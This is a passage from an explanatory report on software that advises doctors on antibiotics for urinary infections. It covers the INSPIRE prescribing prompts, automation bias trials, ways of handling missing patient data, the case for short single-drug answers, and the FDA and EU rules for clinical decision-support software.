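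Part of that shift may have come from other measures, because the hospitals with prompts also had monthly coaching calls, teaching on how the software estimated risk, and reports on individual doctors' prescribing. Gohil and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects, but they believe the prompt mattered most because prescribing changed within three months and education usually takes longer. No group of doctors saw the recommendation without the risk estimate, so the trials cannot show whether the estimate itself influenced prescribing.

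The teaching suggests a way to keep the display short. Doctors learned, when no patient was waiting, how the estimates worked and how common resistant bacteria were in their own hospital, so the prompt could be brief.

Many of the rejections were probably unnecessary. In the UTI trial, fewer than 6% of the patients whom the software rated as low-risk had resistant bacteria. If the patients whose doctors rejected the prompt were typical of that group, only about five in every 90 needed the broader drug. Some doctors will have had good reasons, such as a culture from another hospital that the software could not see.

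Alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts because there are so many, may also have played a part. The same doctors received prompts for UTI and pneumonia during the same months, and Gohil and colleagues could not tell whether this made the doctors more familiar with the prompts or more tired of them. Interrupting only when an order conflicts with the advice, as INSPIRE did, at least spares doctors whose orders already follow it.

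### What happens when the advice is wrong

Doctors can follow bad advice as well as ignore good advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a suggestion because a machine made it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested for it in 457 American hospital clinicians, who read written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure and decided whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

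| Help given | Diagnostic accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Accurate AI model | 2.9 points higher |
| Accurate model with explanations | 4.4 points higher |
| Deliberately biased model | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased model with explanations | 9.1 points lower |

The harm from the biased model was larger than the benefit from the accurate one. Explanations in the form of images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model reduced the harm by only about two points, a difference that could be due to chance.

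In a newer randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

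That gap probably overstates automation bias. The comparison group had correct advice on all six cases, so some of the difference comes from losing that help rather than from being misled. Jabbour and colleagues included a baseline without AI, so their result is a better guide to the harm from wrong advice. Both trials used written diagnostic cases. With antibiotic advice, doctors may be more sceptical because the drugs are familiar, or less careful because the choice is routine.

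The INSPIRE doctors rejected about nine prompts in ten, while the doctors in these diagnostic trials often followed wrong advice. Timing may explain the difference. The INSPIRE prompt appeared after the doctor had chosen a drug, and people tend to stick to a choice they have made. In the diagnostic trials, the doctors saw the advice before they chose. A doctor who asks "Which antibiotic should I use for urinary tract infections?" has not chosen yet either, so over-reliance is the bigger risk for a question-answering system.

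### Whether explanations and citations help

An explanation protects a doctor only if the doctor can recognise errors in it. Anyone who has met the patient or can see her results can easily check "Woman, 82, eGFR 42", whereas a highlighted patch on an X-ray is hard to judge. If the software has used another patient's blood test, or one from four years ago, the doctor has a fair chance of noticing.

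References are harder to use in this way, because a reader has to open one to check it. The best measurements of how often people do so come from the general public. Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults, who clicked a link inside the AI summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. Doctors have more at stake and more training, so they may click more often, but it is risky to design a tool that depends on it.

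References that doctors don't open may also reassure them wrongly, so it is safer to quote the guideline's condition beside the drug. The guideline's date and issuing body belong next to the quotation, so that doctors can tell if the system has quoted the wrong guideline.

Researchers could test whether citations reduce over-reliance by giving doctors wrong antibiotic advice in three forms: without a source, with a reference, and with a quoted sentence that contradicts the advice. The share of doctors in each group who prescribed the wrong drug would measure over-reliance more directly than ratings of trust.

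### Three ways to get the missing facts

A system can read a missing fact from the record, ask the doctor for it, or assume something and state the assumption.

| Method | Cost to the doctor | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Read the record | None at the time | The fact is missing, old or in another organisation's record |
| Ask | A few seconds for each question | The doctor gives a hurried answer or avoids the question |
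| State the assumption | A few words to read | The doctor does not read it |

Having the software read the patient's record saves the doctor the most time, but it takes the most work for the hospital, because someone has to connect the software to the record system and control access to patients' data. The INSPIRE researchers included only hospitals that used the MEDITECH record system.

The record may also look more complete than it is. INSPIRE's software had data on earlier antibiotics only from visits to HCA's hospitals and emergency departments, so it would have missed a recent course that a family doctor prescribed. In the abdominal trial, the researchers reminded doctors that the prompt relied on the available record and to consider anything they knew from elsewhere. A display can show the same limit with "none in this record" instead of "none".

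Asking questions can fill these gaps, but it takes time. If each question takes five seconds, asking about all ten patient facts takes 50 seconds, nearly all of the Iowa doctors' median time of one minute. Extra questions can also delay a good answer, as they did in Yang and Wu's tests.

The reason a doctor enters for an antibiotic order can be unreliable. The INSPIRE hospitals required a reason for every order. Among patients who left hospital with a diagnosis of UTI, doctors had entered UTI as the reason for only about 65%, and for abdominal infections the share was just over half. Most of the mismatch probably reflects an uncertain diagnosis on the first day. The researchers found little sign that doctors picked another reason to avoid the prompt, since the shares were nearly the same in hospitals with and without prompts. Software that relied on the entered reason would have missed about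 a third of the patients with UTIs.

Stating an assumption is the easiest method to add to a system that has no access to records. It works well for facts the doctor already has in mind, but badly for facts doctors tend to overlook, such as the interaction between trimethoprim and spironolactone. Automation bias makes it weaker still, because a doctor who trusts the answer may not read the assumption stated below it.

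The choice between stating an assumption and asking first can sensibly depend on how much harm a wrong assumption would do. If the software wrongly assumes that the woman of 30 is not pregnant, she gets three days of nitrofurantoin instead of seven, and no urine sample is taken. The doctor has a good chance of catching this error because the assumption is stated. If the software wrongly assumes that the woman of 82 can take penicillin, the first tablet could cause a severe allergic reaction. Her display therefore shows a question about allergy before it names any drug, and mentions the missing urine cultures in a note.

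## When one recommended drug is enough

The mock displays for the women of 30 and 82 suit a doctor who has something to decide. Often there is little to decide, because the patient is an otherwise healthy woman with cystitis and her area recommends the same drug for nearly everyone like her. An answer for her doctor could be this short (the date is invented):

> The area prescribing guide (June 2026) recommends **nitrofurantoin 100 mg modified-release, twice a day for 3 days**. The full guide covers men, pregnancy, fever, pain in the side, eGFR below 45 and earlier resistant cultures.

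That is 36 words, which take about nine seconds to read. It still names one drug, but it also gives the regimen, the exceptions and the source, which "trimethoprim 200mg" does not.

### The case for the short answer

The committee that wrote an area guide had weeks to compare resistance, side effects, price and supply. A doctor who repeats the comparison in a one-minute search will probably do it worse. The Boston records support this for simple infections. An algorithm that used each woman's record and rarely chose a fluoroquinolone prevented only about two more mismatches per 1,000 women than giving everyone nitrofurantoin.

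A shared default is also easier to correct. If resistance rises or a drug runs short, the committee changes one entry in the guide, and thousands of prescriptions change as a result. Pharmacists can look for prescriptions that depart from the guide and ask why.

A full display takes longer to read than a short answer, and a rough calculation shows when the extra time is worthwhile. Suppose the difference is 16 seconds, and doctors overlook one exception in five with the short answer and one in ten with the full display. These error rates are invented.

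| Among 1,000 patients | Exceptions | Errors the full display prevents | Extra reading time per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly young, healthy women | 50 | 5 | 53 minutes |
| Mostly older patients | 300 | 30 | 9 minutes |

Nearly an hour of a doctor's time is a lot to spend preventing one course of the wrong length, but little to spend preventing a penicillin prescription for someone with a severe allergy. The case for a short answer is therefore strongest for young, healthy patients and mild errors, and much weaker for older people. In the British records that Crellin and colleagues studied, about one antibiotic course in seven went to someone whose last eGFR was below 45, so defaulting to nitrofurantoin would have been wrong for many of them because of kidney function alone.

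### Default orders and local tools

A default order is a drug, dose and length that the ordering software fills in unless the doctor changes it. The INSPIRE prompts came close to this by naming one drug that doctors could order with one click. Together with coaching and feedback, they cut broad-spectrum treatment by 17% to 35%, although doctors accepted only about one prompt in ten. This suggests that one clearly stated preference can change prescribing habits.

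A true default would probably have a larger effect than a prompt, because the doctor sees it before choosing and has to act to refuse it. This also makes a bad default more dangerous. If a recommendation is wrong for 500 patients in 10,000, then 50 get the wrong drug when doctors accept it one time in ten, and 450 when they accept it nine times in ten. The higher acceptance rate is plausible, because doctors in trials of automation bias often followed wrong advice that they saw before deciding.

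Hospitals and local areas also publish their guides as phone apps, where the doctor selects an infection and sees the local first choice. The closest evidence comes from UTI Smart-Set, a tool whose users had fewer mismatches when they followed its advice. But doctors chose when to follow it, and it also used each patient's predicted resistance, so this is weak evidence about an app that only displays a list.

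A chatbot can replace such an app only if it is given the text of the local guide. In the imaging study by Bazerbachi and colleagues, models followed a foreign guideline far more often when they had its full text than when they had only its name.

### What the short answer depends on

Recommending a single drug is enough only if someone has recently weighed the options for the local area and given the doctor a way to check that the patient is not an exception.

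In a model's answer, "first choice" can mean a committee's decision or merely the drug that appears most often in the model's training documents. Readers can tell which it is if the answer names the issuing body, provided that the system took the answer from that body's guide and did not add the name afterwards. They also need to know which place the recommendation is for. A Dutch five-day course of nitrofurantoin would look sensible to an English doctor, whose guideline recommends three days.

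How recent the guide has to be depends on how soon resistance or a supply problem could rule out its first choice. Trimethoprim resistance in England rose by about 0.7 percentage points a year between 2021 and 2025. At that pace, nitrofurantoin resistance, now 1.9%, would take about 26 years to reach 20%, although a newly spreading strain could raise it much faster. A three-year-old cystitis guide may therefore still have the right first choice. A sepsis guide can go out of date sooner. If 82% of local bacteria are susceptible to its first drug and the threshold is 80%, the same yearly change would push the drug below the threshold in about three years. Supply can change within weeks, so a committee needs a quick way to replace a drug in the guide between full reviews.

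A guide should list the exceptions beside the drug, giving priority to those that doctors tend to forget. Few doctors need reminding that a patient is male, but many seem to overlook the interaction between trimethoprim and spironolactone, so a guide with trimethoprim as its first choice should name it. Software with access to the patient's record could check for exceptions and show the recommendation alone only when it finds none. It should not treat a missing result as normal, because some older patients have no kidney test on record.

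### The four criteria in American law

Once software applies a guide to a particular patient, it may count as a medical device, which its maker must show to be safe and effective. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA guidance of January 2026, which is not legally binding, explains how the agency reads the exemption. Software has to meet all four of these criteria:

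1. **No images or signals.** It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as a heart tracing. Reading a potassium result from the record is allowed, but turning a test's raw signal into that result is not.
2. **Medical information.** It displays, analyses or prints information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines and published studies.
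3. **Recommendations to a professional.** It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Software that advises patients does not qualify.
4. **Independent review.** It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The FDA's examples of exempt functions include software that shows which drugs on a hospital's formulary are approved for a disease, as long as it meets the fourth criterion. They also include sets of standard orders for a clinician to choose from. A local antibiotic list in an app seems to fit these examples well. It is less clear whether a pre-filled order would be exempt, because the clinician is no longer choosing from a set.

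### The change from 2022

The FDA changed its policy on single recommendations in 2026, but the statutory criteria stayed the same. In its September 2022 guidance, the agency read the third criterion as requiring a list of options, reasoning that a clinician who sees only one answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information. According to the law firm Covington, this reading was hard to apply when only one option was medically right, because developers seemed to need a list anyway.

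The FDA still holds that software recommending one specific treatment fails the third criterion. However, it now says it will not enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy is called enforcement discretion, and the FDA could withdraw it by revising its guidance. The software is still legally a device. Covington does not consider the new guidance a fundamental shift towards deregulation.

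The 2026 version also moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth, because a hurried clinician may have no time to review the basis for a recommendation. Under the 2022 version, software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion. Choosing an antibiotic for cystitis is rarely that urgent, but choosing the first drug for septic shock usually is, so a system that advises on both could be exempt for one patient and a regulated device for another.

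In the transcript of an FDA briefing for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official gives the example of software that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA would choose not to regulate it, assuming that it fails only the third criterion and that only one output is clinically appropriate. If the software also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose a bacterial infection, it would fail the first criterion and the FDA would regulate it.

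The INSPIRE prompt, which gave a risk estimate and one drug, shows how the policy might work in a hospital. The FDA treats a single risk score, like a single drug recommendation, as a specific output. At the briefing, officials said that enforcement discretion can cover a single score when giving only one is clinically appropriate, and that using software in acute care does not by itself make it a device.

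### What the fourth criterion asks software to show

The FDA recommends that developers provide several kinds of information so that a clinician can review a recommendation. They may use another approach that achieves the same thing. The right-hand column applies each FDA recommendation to cystitis.

| What the FDA recommends showing | For a cystitis recommendation |
|---|---|
| Intended use, user and patients | For GPs treating non-pregnant women with suspected cystitis; not for sepsis |
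| Inputs, how to obtain them and what quality they need | Symptoms, temperature, allergies, and an eGFR with its date and equation |
| Basis: the logic or method, and the data behind it | Area guide and its date, or a prediction model and the hospitals that supplied its records |
| Validation: results of studies, and groups in which performance is poor or unknown | Share of mismatches in later patients; no test in care homes |
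| Facts about this patient | Woman, 82, eGFR 42, new pain on urination |
| What is unknown, missing or unexpected | No earlier urine cultures in this record |

In one FDA example, software that ranks cancer drugs for a patient can be exempt from regulation as a device if it identifies the studies that best match the patient, gives access to the full reports and shows the drugs' warnings. In another, similar software that ranks depression treatments is regulated as a device because it does none of these things. An antibiotic answer such as "pivmecillinam 400 mg", with no warning about penicillin allergy, would have the same weakness.

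Showing everything in the table at once would make the answer harder to use. To avoid information overload, the FDA advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available as appropriate. Some material, such as the validation results, can go in the product's labelling, the documents that accompany the software, where a hospital pharmacist can study it before anyone uses the system. The patient's eGFR has to be in the answer itself. Developers may need to test whether clinicians can use the information, but the FDA does not prescribe a particular kind of test.

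Covington points out that the guidance does not explain how language models could meet the criteria. At the briefing, an FDA official said that software that uses a language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables a clinician to review the basis for its recommendation. That seems easier for a system that quotes a dated local guide than for one that answers from its training alone, because nobody could set out the basis for the latter's answer in a few lines. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

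### What the antibiotic example leaves out

The three inputs in the FDA's antibiotic example do not include local resistance, so two patients with the same symptoms and history would get the same drug even if resistance to it were 10% in one patient's area and 40% in the other's. The example also omits kidney function, allergies, pregnancy and earlier urine cultures. Software with only the three inputs might well recommend nitrofurantoin for the 82-year-old woman, because her symptoms would not reveal that her eGFR is 42.

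The example illustrates a legal category and does not set a clinical standard for inputs. Elsewhere in the guidance, the FDA encourages developers to include more inputs. It expects recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information", and for an antibiotic, local resistance is surely material. It also recommends describing the data behind an algorithm, including where they were collected, so that clinicians can judge whether the data represent their patients. A doctor at a veterans' clinic could then see that a model was built on data from women in Boston, whose bacteria resisted ciprofloxacin far less often. But a doctor with only a minute will not look for this in the labelling, so the hospital has to check before installing the software.

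### How often only one drug is appropriate

The FDA's policy depends on there being only one clinically appropriate option, but Covington notes that the guidance does not define how a developer should decide whether there is only one. In cystitis, the answer changes with small details about the patient. The table applies NICE's recommendations.

| Patient with cystitis | Suitable first drugs | Only one? |
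|---|---|---|
| Healthy woman of 30, low risk of trimethoprim resistance | Nitrofurantoin or trimethoprim | No |
| The same woman, after a course of trimethoprim last month | Nitrofurantoin | Yes |
| Woman 22 weeks pregnant | Nitrofurantoin | Yes, unless it is unsuitable for her |
| Woman of 82, eGFR 42, high risk of trimethoprim resistance | Pivmecillinam or fosfomycin | No |
| The same woman, allergic to penicillin | Fosfomycin | Yes |

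The simplest patient has two suitable drugs, so even the case best suited to a short answer does not clearly qualify for the FDA's policy. The Medical Letter lists four preferred first drugs for uncomplicated infections, which gives American doctors even more options. If "appropriate" covers any drug a careful doctor might prescribe, probably only a minority of women with cystitis have just one appropriate drug. If it means the drug at the top of the local list, almost every patient has only one, and the condition hardly restricts anybody. The first reading seems closer to the FDA's wording, which concerns whether other options are appropriate, not which is best.

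On that reading, "trimethoprim 200mg" is an inadequate answer to the question about urinary infections, both because other drugs are also appropriate and because it doesn't give the clinician a basis for the recommendation that they could review.

Developers can avoid the problem by adding an alternative. A ranked list meets the third criterion, and "Alternative: trimethoprim 200 mg twice a day for 3 days if low risk of resistance" takes about four seconds to read. The alternative also gives doctors an option for a patient who felt sick the last time she took nitrofurantoin.

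### The same software in the European Union

EU law sorts medical devices into classes by risk, and the class does not depend on whether software offers one drug or several. Under the current Rule 11, most medical software falls into class IIa (Baker McKenzie, 2025), so an independent assessor called a notified body has to examine it before sale. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes, after an evaluation found that the present system had caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, *Medical devices*). The law firm Gleiss Lutz expects the proposal to move software for diagnosis or treatment generally to class I, which needs no notified body, while Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* concludes that almost all of it would stay in class IIa or higher. The European Parliament's health committee has since approved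 amendments that largely keep the Commission's text (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The proposal is not yet law, so an antibiotic recommender sold in the EU today still has to meet the existing rules.
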